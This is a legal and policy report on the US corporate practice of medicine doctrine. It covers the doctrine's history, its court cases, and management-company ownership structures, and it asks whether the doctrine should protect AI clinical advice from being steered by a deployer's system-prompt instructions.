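# Should the Law Protect an AI System's Clinical Judgment from the Company That Deploys It?

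## What do these laws protect, and what would extending them to AI mean?

The corporate practice rule, or corporate practice of medicine doctrine, is the body of American state law that bars companies without a medical licence from practising medicine or controlling the clinicians who do. California has had it for nearly a century, as the California Attorney General (2026) told an appeals court in March, and most states have some version. Judges and legislators developed it with human clinicians in mind. AI systems now advise clinicians and patients on diagnosis, treatment and where to go next, and the company offering such a system can change its advice by changing its instructions. Should the law stop the company from changing that advice for its own profit, as it often stops a company from pressuring a doctor?

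Suppose a company runs a chain of clinics and also owns an imaging centre. A manager tells a clinic doctor to send every patient who needs a scan to the company's own centre. The company later launches an AI service that patients can consult from home, and head office adds the same instruction to the service's standing instructions. A patient who needs a knee scan ends up at the company's centre whether they consult the doctor or the AI.

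The manager's order to the doctor may be unlawful in many states. Tennessee's *§ 68-11-205* bars a hospital from restricting the referral decisions of the physicians it employs unless three conditions are met: the doctor agreed in writing to the specific restriction when signing the contract, the restriction does not harm the patient in the doctor's reasonable medical judgment, and the hospital tells the patient about it. The hospital bears the burden of proof in a dispute. California's rules are broader. Under the Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine*, a lay person who decides which tests a patient needs, or whether the patient needs a referral, is practising medicine without a licence. *SB 351*, which California passed in 2025, bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with doctors' judgment on the same two matters. The California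 wording clearly covers *whether* a patient should have a scan, but less clearly covers *where*, which is all the manager in the example has dictated.

Federal law gives employers more room to direct where physicians refer patients, though a state can still forbid requirements that federal law allows. The Stark law, a statute on physicians' referrals to businesses with which they have financial ties, lets an employer require in-house referrals on certain conditions. The regulation, quoted in National Law Review's *Requiring Referrals from Employees and Contractors* (2016), calls for a signed written requirement, pay at fair market value and referrals that relate to the work under the contract. The requirement does not apply if the patient prefers another provider, if the insurer picks the provider, or if the physician judges the referral to be against the patient's best medical interests.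 Regulators kept all three exceptions when they revised the rules in 2020, according to the law firm Horty Springer (2021), and an employer may set a percentage of patients who must stay in-house.

Tennessee and the federal regulators both rely on a doctor who can look at the individual patient and refuse to follow the company's instruction. When the instruction is built into an AI service, the company has no employed physician to sign the restriction or judge it harmful. The statutes protect "the professional judgment of physicians", which on a literal reading excludes software. On another reading, the company is at greater legal risk than before, because it now decides where patients go with no licensed person involved. The question is unsettled. Samuels's *AI Is Creeping Into Every Aspect of Our Lives* (2025) observes that these laws were not written with AI in mind but may apply to it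 anyway. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) calls California's version "particularly relevant" to AI in healthcare. Samuels also notes that an April 2024 report on AI from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) holds the physician ultimately responsible for its use, which is little help where no physician is involved. In May 2026 the federation appointed a group to draft recommendations on regulating AI in medical practice (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

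### The rule in three parts

Lawyers usually state the rule as three prohibitions. A lay entity, meaning a person or company without a licence to practise the profession, may not own a medical practice, employ clinicians to treat patients, or control clinical judgment. Clinical judgment covers decisions about a particular patient's diagnosis, treatment, referral or follow-up.

North Carolina has a simple form of the ownership ban, under which medical practices must belong to professionals licensed by the state board, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *On the podcast* (2026). Doctors who want to work through a company can form a professional corporation, which may practise medicine because licensed clinicians own it. Every state allows these corporations, but the terms differ. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of US doctors, gave examples in its 2015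 *Issue brief*. Arkansas requires every officer, director and shareholder to hold a medical licence, while Colorado lets physician assistants own shares as long as physicians keep the majority. A lay company can still run the business side of a practice under contract, and most modern litigation is about how much control such management companies acquire.

The employment ban is less uniform. *The Corporate Practice of Medicine*, from The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition, counts thirty-three states that bar lay companies from employing physicians. A *Wall Street Journal* count, which the law firm Carrington Coleman relayed in *Wade's Health Law Highlights for May 19, 2026* (2026), found corporate-medicine bans of some kind in about thirty. Such counts can be expected to differ because the rule doesn't come from a single federal law. DLA Piper's *Corporate practice of medicine enforcement*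 (2026) describes a patchwork of statutes, regulations, court decisions, attorney general opinions and board guidance, under which a contract can be acceptable in one state and unlawful in another.

Many states also exempt hospitals, sometimes only for certain places or specialties. Texas lets hospitals in counties of fewer than 50,000 people employ physicians. Tennessee lets hospitals employ most kinds of doctor but, with narrow exceptions, not radiologists, anaesthesiologists, pathologists or emergency physicians. These exemptions matter for AI because a hospital may well be the organisation that configures the system.

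But hospitals exempt from the employment ban are seldom free to direct care. The AMA found that Texas, California and Indiana all let hospitals employ doctors only if the hospital doesn't interfere with their medical judgment, and Illinois requires the employer and doctor to sign a statement to that effect. Louisiana's medical board even accepted employment by an ordinary business corporation, provided the employer doesn't try to "impose or substitute its judgment for that of the physician". So the ban on control remains in some places that have relaxed their bans on ownership and employment.

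California interprets the ban on control broadly. The Medical Board of California reserves to physicians the choice of tests and treatments, but also decisions about how many patients a doctor must see in a given period, how the practice codes and bills its services, and which medical equipment to approve. The California Attorney General argues that a lay company breaks the rule by keeping a right to control the practice, even if it never uses that right.

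Bans on fee-splitting and the closely related practice of paying for referrals accompany the rule. Fee-splitting means sharing a clinician's professional fee with someone who did not earn it by treating the patient. On referrals, Section 650 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime for licensed professionals to offer or accept a rebate, commission or other reward for referring patients, punishable by a fine of up to $50,000, imprisonment or both. This would apply to a doctor who took a cash bonus for each scan. It is harder to apply to the AI service, because software collects no bonus and a deployer that takes a commission from an outside imaging centre may not hold a licence.

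Of these prohibitions, only the ban on lay control could extend to AI systems, and it would need adjusting. Taken literally, a ban on lay ownership would outlaw nearly every commercial product, because companies own the software. The employment ban would not apply, because an AI system is not an employee. If keeping a right to control were enough to break the law, every company that offers a clinical AI system would be in violation, since each can rewrite the system's instructions at any time. A workable extension would have to depend on what the instructions do.

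The case for trying to extend the ban to AI comes from the reasons behind it. In slides for a public meeting, the Medical Board of California (2015) explained that the ban exists so that whoever makes medical decisions understands the medical consequences, has an ethical duty to put the patient first, and answers to the board. An AI system fits that description badly because, whatever it understands, it has no licence for the board to revoke. But the head-office employee who writes its instructions fits no better, and may understand less medicine. The ban keeps that employee from deciding where a doctor's patients go. It would be strange if the same employee could decide this for far more patients by adding a sentence to an AI system's instructions.

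### The parties to an AI deployment

A medical practice under the old rule involved a doctor, a patient and perhaps an intruding company. An AI deployment involves a developer, a deployer, a patient and sometimes a clinician. The *developer* trains the model. The *deployer*, which some developers call the operator, configures an AI system built on that model and offers it to clinicians or patients. The deployer might be a hospital, a clinic chain, an insurer or a start-up, and one company can be both developer and deployer.

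A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model before any conversation starts. The user usually cannot see it, and the deployer can change it without retraining the model.

Deployers can also configure a model in other ways, such as choosing which documents it searches. Most configuration is harmless or helpful. A skin clinic might tell its system to discuss only skin conditions, and a hospital might have its system give the hospital's own emergency number. *Steering* means configuring the system so that its advice serves the deployer's interest over the patient's. Telling the system to mention the deployer's imaging centre downstairs is probably not steering. Telling it to always recommend that centre may be, if another centre is cheaper or better for the patient. Telling it to recommend a scan for any knee pain almost certainly is, if the deployer's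 motive is to sell scans.

The clinician's role in AI-assisted care varies widely. In the AMA's 2026 survey, cited in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), 81% of responding physicians said they use AI tools professionally. When they do, the AI's advice still goes through a licensed person before it reaches the patient. Utah has begun to allow exceptions. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) describes a pilot in which the state lets software from Doctronic, a company that markets itself as an AI doctor, renew prescriptions autonomously.

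Developers and drug companies can also have a commercial interest in what an AI system recommends. One anonymous clinician in the survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) worried about whether "pharma or AI companies are able to influence the AI recommendations" for commercial reasons. A single respondent's worry is not evidence that this happens, but a law aimed only at clinic chains could fail to cover a developer that partners with a drug company.

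### Three proposals that are easy to confuse

People who want the corporate practice rule to "cover AI" can mean quite different things.

Some want to protect clinicians from their employer's AI. In the example, the doctor would have to be free to ignore the software when it recommends the company's imaging centre, and the chain could not punish the refusal. This would apply the existing rule to a new kind of pressure. States have begun to require human decisions in insurance too. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) reports that Nebraska passed a law in June 2025 requiring a physician or other qualified professional to conduct the final review of certain claims. Existing lists of decisions reserved for doctors could also be extended to cover AI. The AAEM, an association of emergency physicians, holds that only a physician should decide which patients see a doctor and which see a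 non-physician practitioner, and that wording would need little change to include software.

This report is mainly about a different protection, which would shield the AI system's own output from its deployer. Under it, the chain would break the law by writing the self-serving referral instruction, whether or not a doctor ever read the result. Even a doctor who is free to disagree may have no reason to if the system recommends the company's centre and nothing shows that head office put the recommendation there. In a service like Utah's, there may be no one to overrule the advice at all.

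Others would bar companies from offering clinical AI at all, or at least AI that acts without a clinician, because they think such a company is practising medicine without a licence. Samuels suggests that states use the corporate practice rule to limit AI acting as an autonomous physician. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) calls for "heightened vigilance" from boards where AI takes on functions traditionally reserved for licensed professionals, and notes that Utah's own medical licensing board had called for suspending the prescription pilot.

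Organised groups oppose that. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) argues that patients will use AI whatever legislatures do, that shortages and waiting times harm people now, and that supervised use inside the health system is safer than prohibition. Under another model bill, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a state would license a company to operate clinical AI services. That would be quite a reversal, because the licence would give a corporation something close to what the corporate practice rule has always denied it.

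The outcome of that dispute affects how much protecting AI output matters. If states ban autonomous clinical AI and the ban holds, a clinician will review most advice, and steering will mainly affect what clinicians see. If states license companies to run such systems, the instructions may be the last place where anyone can put the company's interest ahead of the patient's, or prevent that.

### What "judgment" means for a machine

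An AI system's "clinical judgment" here means the process that takes in facts about a patient and produces advice for that patient. The legal question doesn't depend on whether the system thinks or deserves any professional independence. A law protecting this process could protect patients without giving the system rights, just as a law against rigging petrol pumps protects motorists without giving the pumps rights.

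Existing law already leans towards tying clinical judgment to a particular patient. Illinois defines a doctor's professional judgment by its use in caring for "a particular patient at a particular time", as the AMA notes. The definition assumes a physician, but it is the focus on an individual patient that separates this judgment from general medical knowledge. ALEC's bill draws a similar line for AI without assuming a physician. It separates "informational AI", which supplies information without suggesting a specific clinical action, from "advisory AI", which analyses patient-specific data to produce possible diagnoses or treatment suggestions for a clinician or directly for a patient. A chatbot that tells anyone who asks what a knee scan costs would be informational. Once it has read a patient's history and suggested a scan, it is advisory, and an instruction to favour the company's own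 imaging centre could distort its clinical judgment.

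## Why were companies barred from practising medicine?

The corporate practice rule grew out of a dispute over who could employ doctors. By the late nineteenth century, railways, mines and factories were hiring doctors to treat their workers and the workers' families, an arrangement known as contract practice. Other companies hired doctors and sold their services to the public. Huberfeld (2004), in *Be Not Afraid of Change*, adds a third new employer, the hospitals that public agencies and philanthropists were founding. Doctors feared that all these employers would control their incomes, patient numbers and methods of treatment.

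Critics of the companies were also concerned about patients. Monnich (2001), in *Bringing Order to Cybermedicine*, recounts their complaints that company doctors had to see too many people and that lay managers were deciding whom a doctor could treat and how much care to provide. In 1912 the AMA declared it unprofessional for a doctor to work under corporate control. In 1922 its judicial council cited the legal profession as a precedent, arguing that if a corporation should not practise law, it should certainly not practise medicine, because patients have a more intimate relationship with their doctors than clients have with their lawyers. In 1934 the AMA condemned contracts under which lay people profited directly from a doctor's services. These positions did not have the force of law, but Monnich says they influenced the judges and legislators who made the rule binding.

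### Three reasons from the courts

Most medical practice acts did not mention corporations. They listed what a person needed for a licence and banned practice without one, so the judges who applied them to companies in the 1930s had to explain why. They gave three reasons, which later led to different exceptions.

The simplest reason was that a company cannot hold a medical licence. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on this in *People v. United Medical Service* (1936). The company ran a low-cost clinic in Chicago, where licensed doctors did all the medical work. The state asked the court to strip the company of the power to treat patients, and won. The court held that only an individual could meet the requirements for a licence, and that hiring people who had met them was not enough. It had explained why a year earlier in *Allison*, a dentistry case, saying that a professional needs a conscience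 and a loyalty to patients "even to the extent of sacrificing pecuniary profit". It repeated those words in *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center* (1997).

One critic whom Monnich quotes compared this to arguing that a company can't run a trucking business because it can't get a driver's licence. The comparison seems fair. A company's lack of a medical licence explains why it may not perform surgery itself, but not why it may not employ a surgeon. The courts needed another reason to prohibit that.

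The main argument in the California Supreme Court's *Painless Parker v. Board of Dental Exam* (1932) was that an employee has divided loyalties. Edgar Parker was a dentist who had legally changed his first name to Painless. He set up a corporation, Painless Parker Dentist, which leased its offices and bought its supplies from a second company, Associated Dental Supply. None of the supply company's directors was a dentist. The dental offices sent it their takings, and it paid the rent and the dentists' salaries. Whatever remained belonged to the supply company or to an affiliate in Delaware. Today's management companies use a similar structure. The state dental board suspended Parker's licence for five years, mainly for helping an unlicensed company to practise dentistry.

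California's dental act helped the board because it already defined dentistry to include managing a place where dental operations are performed. Parker replied that the state had no constitutional power to regulate the purely business side of a practice. The court refused to separate the business side from the professional side, since "either one may extend into the domain of the other". Otherwise, a lay owner could break every professional standard without answering to the board, and the dentist could plead that he was only an employee. The court also drew on an earlier case about a company that supplied its members with lawyers, and concluded that dentists who put their employer first would owe patients only "a secondary and divided loyalty".

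Justice Langdon dissented, adopting the opinion of a lower court that had sided with Parker. That court had warned that the act, read literally, would make it a crime to manage a hospital or clinic where dentists worked, or for a dentist's widow to keep his office open with licensed staff.

The remaining reason was the danger that profit would override the patient's interest. This concern appears in *Parker*, where the court declared dentistry "not open to commercial exploitation", but it mattered more in the California Supreme Court's *People v. Pacific Health Corp* (1938). Pacific Health sold contracts to healthy people and paid their medical bills if they fell ill, provided they used a doctor from its list. The company argued that it employed no doctors and only paid independent ones for their work. The court answered that a doctor's divided loyalty was equally harmful whether the company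 paid a salary or fees.

Pacific Health then warned that a ruling against it would outlaw the health schemes of unions, charities and fraternal societies. The court disagreed. It reasoned that the main evils of corporate practice came from the conflict between a doctor's obligations and an employer's profit motive, so the objection to corporate practice probably didn't apply to nonprofit institutions. Three justices dissented. They found nothing in the medical act that forbade the plan, and thought courts should not obstruct new ways of providing care that people on low incomes needed.

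Officials elsewhere also treated the money as decisive. The Ohio Attorney General (1947) advised that a company was practising dentistry if it charged its employees for treatment by its dentist and kept the fees, but not if the treatment was free.

### How the rule loosened

State legislators weakened the argument from licensing when they passed professional corporation statutes. The judges in *Parker* had thought that no artificial entity could possess a dentist's learning or moral character, but under the 2007 California Code, for example, a dental corporation "is entitled to practice dentistry". After these statutes passed, it mattered less whether a corporation could practise and more who owned and ran it.

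Congress made a larger exception with the Health Maintenance Organization Act of 1973. A health maintenance organisation, or HMO, provides care to its members out of a fixed budget. Monnich points out that HMOs have many of the features the rule was meant to prevent, including doctors who work as employees and lay managers who have a budget to keep and can influence treatment. Congress still wanted more HMOs because it hoped they would slow the rise in health costs. The Act overrode state laws that required every director of an HMO to be a doctor. It left the rest of the corporate practice rule alone, but many commentators took the Act as a decision in favour of competing corporate health plans.

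In *Garcia v. Texas State Board of Medical Examiners*, decided the following year, a federal court nonetheless upheld Texas's refusal to charter a nonprofit health association that planned to employ doctors. The court asked, "Where do budget considerations end and patient care begin?" The question points to a weakness in the nonprofit exemption that *Pacific Health* had suggested. A nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich, but its managers may still have a budget to meet and can press doctors to save money.

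Hospitals became exempt in several ways. Some courts never applied the rule to them. A Missouri court said in 1907 that a hospital corporation that merely receives patients and employs doctors to treat them is not practising medicine. Other courts exempted nonprofit hospitals, for the reason given in *Pacific Health*. The Illinois judges in *Berlin* adopted an exemption that covered for-profit hospitals too.

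In 1992, Richard Berlin signed a five-year contract with a nonprofit hospital. The contract barred him from competing within fifty miles for two years after he left. He resigned in 1994 and started work at a clinic about a mile away. When the hospital tried to enforce the restriction, he argued that the whole contract was void because a corporation could not lawfully employ a doctor. Two lower courts agreed, but the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against him because the hospital was licensed. Illinois licensed hospitals to treat patients and required them to do so in emergencies, which they could hardly do without doctors. *United Medical Service* still applied to companies with no such licence.

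The court dealt with the other two reasons more briefly. Hospitals generally had a separate medical staff responsible for the quality of care, which eased the worry about lay control. Hospitals also owed patients a legal duty of their own, and the arrival of HMOs had already changed attitudes to commerce in medicine. Two justices dissented because the legislature had written express exceptions for HMOs and professional corporations but none for hospitals. In light of this decision, the supreme court ordered the Illinois Appellate Court to reconsider another case, in which it had voided a hospital doctor's contract under the rule.

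*Berlin* leaves open what should happen when a hospital interferes with a doctor's medical judgment. Dr Berlin's contract gave the hospital no control over his judgment, apart from oversight by its professional medical staff, and he never claimed that lay managers had tried to influence it. The court had to decide who could employ him, but not what his employer could tell him to do.

According to Monnich, a California appeal court held in 1996 that public hospital districts could hire doctors as independent contractors but not as employees, because an employer has the right to control how a doctor works. But the state's supreme court had ruled earlier, in a case involving a for-profit company called Pacific Health, that it made no difference whether doctors were contractors or employees.

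### Did the rule protect patients or doctors?

Critics say that doctors created the rule to protect themselves from competition, as medieval guilds protected their members, and that it harmed patients. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the AMA. In its code of the 1930s, which Huberfeld quotes, the AMA condemned lay profit from a doctor's work as "unfair competition with the profession at large" as well as a harm to the public. An AMA bureau wrote in 1936 that organised medicine had modelled itself on the historical guilds.

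The rule's targets also support the charge. United Medical Service ran a low-cost clinic, Pacific Health sold an early form of health insurance, and the Texas association was a nonprofit. According to the Missouri Attorney General (1938), the St. Louis Medical Society tried that year to force a hospital to stop treating its patients solely with its own employed doctors. The judges in *Parker*, *United Medical Service* and *Pacific Health* predicted harm to patients, but none identified a patient the company had harmed. In both *Allison* and *Berlin*, the clinician invoked the rule to escape a promise not to compete with a former employer. The AMA and several medical societies filed briefs supporting Dr Berlin.

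The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, took up the complaint in 1975. Antitrust law had barely affected the profession before then. *Antitrust Enforcement in the Medical Services Industry* counts only one great victory in the health sector before that year, a 1943 Supreme Court ruling against the AMA. In June 1975 the Supreme Court held in *Goldfarb*, a case about lawyers' fees, that the learned professions were not exempt from antitrust law. Six months later the FTC brought a case against the AMA over its ethical limits on advertising and contract practice.

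The FTC ruled against the AMA in 1979. It found that the limits on contract practice had both the purpose and the effect of restraining competition from group health plans, hospitals and similar organisations. The limits also kept doctors from choosing their own business structures. The FTC ordered the AMA to stop using ethical pronouncements to restrict organisations that non-doctors helped to own or manage. The Second Circuit's *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980) upheld the order with small changes. The U.S. Supreme Court then divided evenly in *American Medical Association et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), which left the order in place.

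By then the AMA no longer argued that its conduct was lawful and contested only the commission's jurisdiction, according to a retrospective by the FTC (2015). The AMA's lawyer, Newton Minow, told the U.S. Supreme Court that the agency was "obsessed with the past", because the AMA had begun to rewrite its standards as soon as *Goldfarb* came out. A dissenting Second Circuit judge had agreed, noting that the AMA's 1977 standards already let doctors work under contract, so long as they were free from "lay interference on professional matters" and put their patients first.

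The historian Ameringer argues that the case hastened the end of the profession's domination of health care. The corporate practice rule survived because state statutes and court decisions stayed in force. The FTC's order bound only the AMA and, through it, the state and local societies that wanted to remain affiliated. The AMA's 1977 standard suggests that a profession can accept corporate employment and still object to corporate control of treatment. The evidence of guild behaviour is much stronger behind the ban on employment than behind the ban on control.

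Huberfeld would abolish the rule through federal legislation that aligned the states. She calls the rule "a relic" and makes three arguments. Doctors no longer practise as independent professionals, so the motives for it have gone. It is also disingenuous to deny that money influences doctors, when the Stark law and similar state laws exist to restrain self-interested referrals. Finally, the rule does nothing to reduce medical errors or improve care, and may hinder the integrated organisations that could.

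Defenders of the rule can use her argument about money to support it. If doctors respond to financial pressure, then an employer who sets their pay can change how they treat patients, and the laws on self-referral show that legislators thought such pressure worth restraining. The law professor Andre Hampton made a similar case in 1998, which Monnich summarises. Hampton wanted to revive the rule to abolish contracts under which insurers make doctors bear part of the cost of care. A doctor with such a contract can lose money by recommending an expensive procedure that would help the patient.

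The rule could still be useful despite its self-interested origin. Doctors wanted to keep their incomes, but a patient can still be worse off if a manager decides on their treatment. The rule's defenders have more trouble answering the charge that it wrongly focuses on ownership. Boss argues in *Medical, Inc* that the rule may have become "merely symbolic", because large companies can influence doctors without formally owning a practice. He would replace the ownership test with a control test, which asks whether a company directly or indirectly influences or dictates clinical decisions. This would answer much of the guild critique, since companies could compete to provide care but would be kept out of decisions about individual patients. It would also be harder to apply, because a regulator can look up who owns a practice but has to investigate who controls it.

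### The 2001 proposal for internet medicine

Monnich wanted to extend the rule to a new technology, the internet. By 2001 patients could consult doctors online and buy prescription drugs after filling in a questionnaire. One site, CyberDocs, charged fifty dollars for a "virtual housecall". State licensing laws rarely mentioned such services, and no federal agency oversaw them.

The quality of online consultations was uneven. Two German researchers had posed as a kidney-transplant patient with painful blisters and written to seventeen sites that offered medical consultations. Of the ten that replied, five correctly diagnosed shingles and recommended prompt treatment, three declined to advise, and two gave questionable advice, including vitamin C and plenty of rainwater. Monnich also worried about commercial motives. A doctor working for an online pharmacy had prescribed Viagra to an undercover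 reporter who had stated on a questionnaire that he did not have erectile dysfunction.

Monnich proposed that state attorneys general and medical boards use the corporate practice rule to shut down medical websites owned by lay people or ordinary companies. Courts would have to read state medical practice acts broadly, or legislatures would have to pass explicit bans. Each state would also need to define which online services counted as medicine. He suggested including diagnosis and prescribing but exempting firms that compiled medical information for a client. ALEC's model bill now draws a comparable line between informational and advisory AI.

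Monnich acknowledged the rule's limits. It would not reach an unlicensed quack who worked alone, and one who lost a corporate job could open his own site. A company could move to any state that declined to enforce the rule. Doctors could be greedy too, as the Viagra case showed, so putting them in charge would not guarantee better care. Monnich therefore offered the rule as a stopgap until states or Congress wrote laws specifically for online medicine. The rule also depended on having doctors to replace the companies, because it would have closed the lay-owned sites and left patients with those that doctors controlled.

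It is unclear whether any state acted on the idea. Three years later, Huberfeld cited Monnich's history of the AMA, not the idea, in an article that called for abolishing the rule.

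## How do management companies gain control of practices they may not own?

A company that cannot legally own a medical practice can still sell services to one. Every practice has to bill insurers, pay its staff and keep its computers running, and none of that requires a medical licence. Management companies, which the industry calls management services organizations (MSOs), do this work for a fee.

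*The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine* (Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) traces management companies to the 1990s, when insurers were pressing doctors to lower their prices and firms offered to merge practices and run them. Many of those firms had collapsed by the end of the decade. Private equity firms, insurers, pharmacies and drug wholesalers fund their successors. Some of these newer companies only handle billing or payroll, while others group practices together to bargain with insurers. The most ambitious control a practice much as an owner would, which requires more than a billing contract.

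### Building the structure

The structure starts with a professional corporation, which needs a licensed owner. California has let doctors form these corporations since 1968. Physicians must hold at least 51% of a medical corporation's shares, according to the California Medical Association (2026). But one physician can be the only shareholder, only director, president and treasurer, so a management company needs to find only one cooperative doctor.

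A management company can buy out an existing practice and install a doctor it has chosen as the owner, or set up a new corporation and pick the owner from the start. Rooke-Ley and colleagues note that this doctor is often an employee of the management company, such as its chief medical officer, who gets licences across the country and can then be the sole owner of the company's practices in each state. LPE Project's *State Efforts to Rein in Corporate Medicine* describes doctors who own dozens or even hundreds of practices on paper and often have no part in patient care. Lawyers call such a doctor a "friendly physician". A plainer term is *nominal owner*, meaning a licensed clinician who owns a practice on paper while a management company controls it.

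The professional corporation then signs a services agreement, often long-term, with the management company. The company takes over the business side of the practice for a fee, so formally it is the practice's supplier.

A further contract determines who may own the practice. Its names include continuity agreement, stock transfer restriction agreement and assignable option. It usually stops the owner from selling shares to an outsider, and often from splitting or diluting them. It also names the events that allow the company to move the shares to another licensed doctor of its choice. Because the company never holds the shares itself, the practice still complies on paper with the ban on lay ownership.

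The company's power depends on which events in the contract let it replace the owner. Some contracts allow this only if the owner retires, becomes disabled or loses their licence. Others allow it if the company decides that the owner has endangered the practice, for instance through fraud or malpractice. California alleged that Carbon Health, a chain of clinics, could replace an owner whenever it decided that the doctor's continued ownership would impair its own ability to provide services (Watkins, 2026, *California AG Settlement Again Targets Friendly PC Model*). The broadest contracts require no reason. In the California lawsuit *Art Center Holdings*, the company could end the owner's consulting contract whenever it liked, and doing so allowed it to choose a new owner.

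The California Attorney General objects in particular that the company can use these rights to replace the owner, while an owner who dismisses the company risks losing the practice. Suppliers don't normally have this power. If a clinic dismisses its cleaning firm, for example, the firm can't choose the clinic's next owner.

### What the other terms do

The management company's fee may be a flat sum, its costs plus a fixed margin, or a percentage of what the practice collects. DLA Piper considers the percentage fee the riskiest, because regulators may think it gives the company a reason to influence clinical decisions. A company with a 35% fee earns more whenever the practice is paid for another scan. The California Medical Association notes that the state's attorney general advised in 1972 that a lay entity may not have a financial interest in a practice's net profits. A share of collections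 is not formally a share of profits, and the practice owes it even in years when it loses money. But a high enough percentage gives the company most of what would otherwise have been the owner's profit.

Many practices also need to borrow, for instance to buy equipment or to cover wages until insurers pay. In Carbon Health's case, California alleged that the practices could borrow only from the management company, at interest rates above the market. The loans came with a first-priority lien, which gave the company first claim on a practice's assets if the practice failed to repay. Watkins adds that the company held a security interest in the owners' shares, and that the contracts required consent for any purchase, debt or contract above $1,000. A practice on such terms can't switch to a bank with a lower rate, and even without the exclusivity clause it would have little left to offer a bank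 as security.

Limits on termination keep the practice in the arrangement. DLA Piper notes that services agreements may run for long terms and give the practice very few grounds to leave early. An owner who finds grounds may still have a loan to repay, and may have to give up their shares.

Other clauses restrict the doctors personally. A non-compete clause, like the one in Dr Berlin's contract with the Illinois hospital, bars a doctor who leaves from working nearby for a time. A doctor who objects to how the company runs the practice may have to either stay or move away. A non-disparagement clause forbids the doctor to criticise the company, so patients and colleagues may never learn why someone left. Plaintiffs in a California case against Envision, a company that staffs emergency rooms, alleged that it used restrictive covenants to limit doctors' independence and mobility. In June 2026,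 the AMA adopted a policy opposing some of the covenants in these contracts.

The services agreement may also give the company daily control of hiring, scheduling, billing and equipment. That control lets the company decide whether patients see a doctor or a less expensive clinician, how long a doctor has with each patient, and which tests the practice can offer on site. Billing can also affect care, because the codes on a bill record what is wrong with the patient. Rooke-Ley and colleagues cite news reports that Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, pressed doctors to see more patients and to record diagnoses the doctors thought were incorrect.

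### A worked example

In this invented example, a clinic collects $10 million a year and spends $5.5 million on clinical costs such as doctors, nurses and supplies. It pays its management company a fee of 35% of collections, plus interest on a loan from the company. The owner, a doctor who works at the clinic, keeps what is left.

The owner comes to believe that patients with several chronic illnesses need longer visits. The clinic's doctors would see fewer patients in the same hours, so collections would fall by 10% while clinical costs and interest stayed the same.

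| $ million a year | Current visits | Longer visits |
|---|---|---|
| Collections | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| Clinical costs | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| Management fee (35%) | 3.50 | 3.15 |
| Loan interest | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Left for the owner | 0.10 | −0.55 |

With longer visits, the clinic would be $550,000 short. Its contract allows it to borrow only from the management company, so the owner would have to ask the company for another loan. At 12% interest, that loan would add $66,000 to the following year's costs, leaving the clinic $616,000 short. The owner keeps the visits short to avoid this debt, and because the company might decide that an owner who runs up such debts is endangering the practice and use its right to choose a new one.

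No one at the management company gave a clinical order. An investigator who read every email between the company and the clinic might find nothing about the length of visits, even though the contracts had made one clinical choice unaffordable. A law that banned only improper instructions, whether to doctors or to software, would not cover this kind of pressure.

The clinic can afford almost no change that costs money. A fall in collections of just over 1.5% would use up everything the owner keeps. If the fee were 25%, the owner would keep $1.1 million with visits at their current length and $350,000 with longer ones. The owner could then choose longer visits, though the cut would be painful.

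A flat fee would not help this owner. If the clinic owed the company $3.5 million regardless of how much it collected, longer visits would leave it $900,000 short, because the company would no longer share the loss. A flat fee gives the company less reason to push for more visits but puts more pressure on the owner to provide them.

An independent clinic would also lose $1 million in revenue if it lengthened its visits, and it would still have to pay for premises, billing and bank loans. If the management company's services are worth $3.5 million, the clinic may simply be a weak business. The arrangement is more worrying if the fee exceeds the value of the services, or if the loan costs more than a bank would charge. The owner would struggle to challenge either, because the company that sets the prices can also choose the next owner.

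### The case for management companies

Rooke-Ley and colleagues list several reasons why doctors often join these arrangements willingly. Management companies can take over paperwork, pay for new technology and help practices cope with contracts that reward them for keeping costs down. A larger group can negotiate higher rates from insurers, which raises doctors' pay, though others must cover the higher prices. Some doctors receive shares in the management company, and those near retirement may receive a large payout. Companies such as Aledade and Pearl Health mainly supply technology and guidance to groups of practices and have less influence on how the practices run.

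Investors can also pay for services that doctors couldn't afford to start alone. The California Medical Association cites a partnership that planned 67 primary care clinics for older patients with an $800 million investment. It is much less certain that management companies generally improve care. Rooke-Ley and colleagues find little evidence of the promised efficiencies and some evidence of higher prices. But few researchers have studied management companies directly, so their brief relies largely on studies of practices with private equity owners. The findings on quality are mixed, and some studies of fertility clinics report better outcomes.

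Pacific Research Institute's *Government Policy Is Consolidating the Practice of Medicine*, a brief from a free-market think tank, also defends management companies as a way for doctors to get capital and expertise without selling to a hospital. Hospitals acquired 7,600 practices between 2019 and 2024, according to Medical Economics' *State crackdowns on ‘corporate medicine’ may be backfiring on independent physicians* (2026). The article relays the institute's warning that Oregon's new limits on ties between practices and management companies could push more doctors into hospital jobs. That could happen, but these acquisitions can't show the law's effect because they came before Oregon passed it in 2025.

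Even the contracts over the owner's shares have an ordinary use. If a sole owner dies or loses their licence, the practice quickly needs another licensed owner, or it may break the ownership rule that critics say these contracts evade. The law firm Benesch defends the contracts on this ground and reports that virtually every management company uses them. Investors and lenders also want them, since a bank that lends against a clinic's future income has reason to worry if one doctor can sell the clinic to a stranger.

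The California Medical Association's defence carries particular weight because the association campaigns for strict enforcement of the corporate practice rule and sponsored SB 351. It points out that the nominal owner structure is also used outside private equity. Some hospitals make their chief medical officer the owner of an affiliated practice and transfer the ownership when someone new takes the job. Nonprofits use similar structures to provide medical care under PACE, a federal programme for frail older people living at home, and under the Ryan White programme for people with HIV. California's rule also applies to these nonprofits, so they can't employ the doctors directly.

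The association agreed that the company in *Art Center Holdings* broke the rule when it replaced the owner to have another doctor fired. But it opposed a general ban on contracts that let a company replace an owner. It argued that a company could control who owns a practice without controlling the care. The practice could have other directors with duties of their own, or a medical director whose authority doesn't depend on who holds the shares. It could also adopt clinical policies that stay in force when the owner changes.

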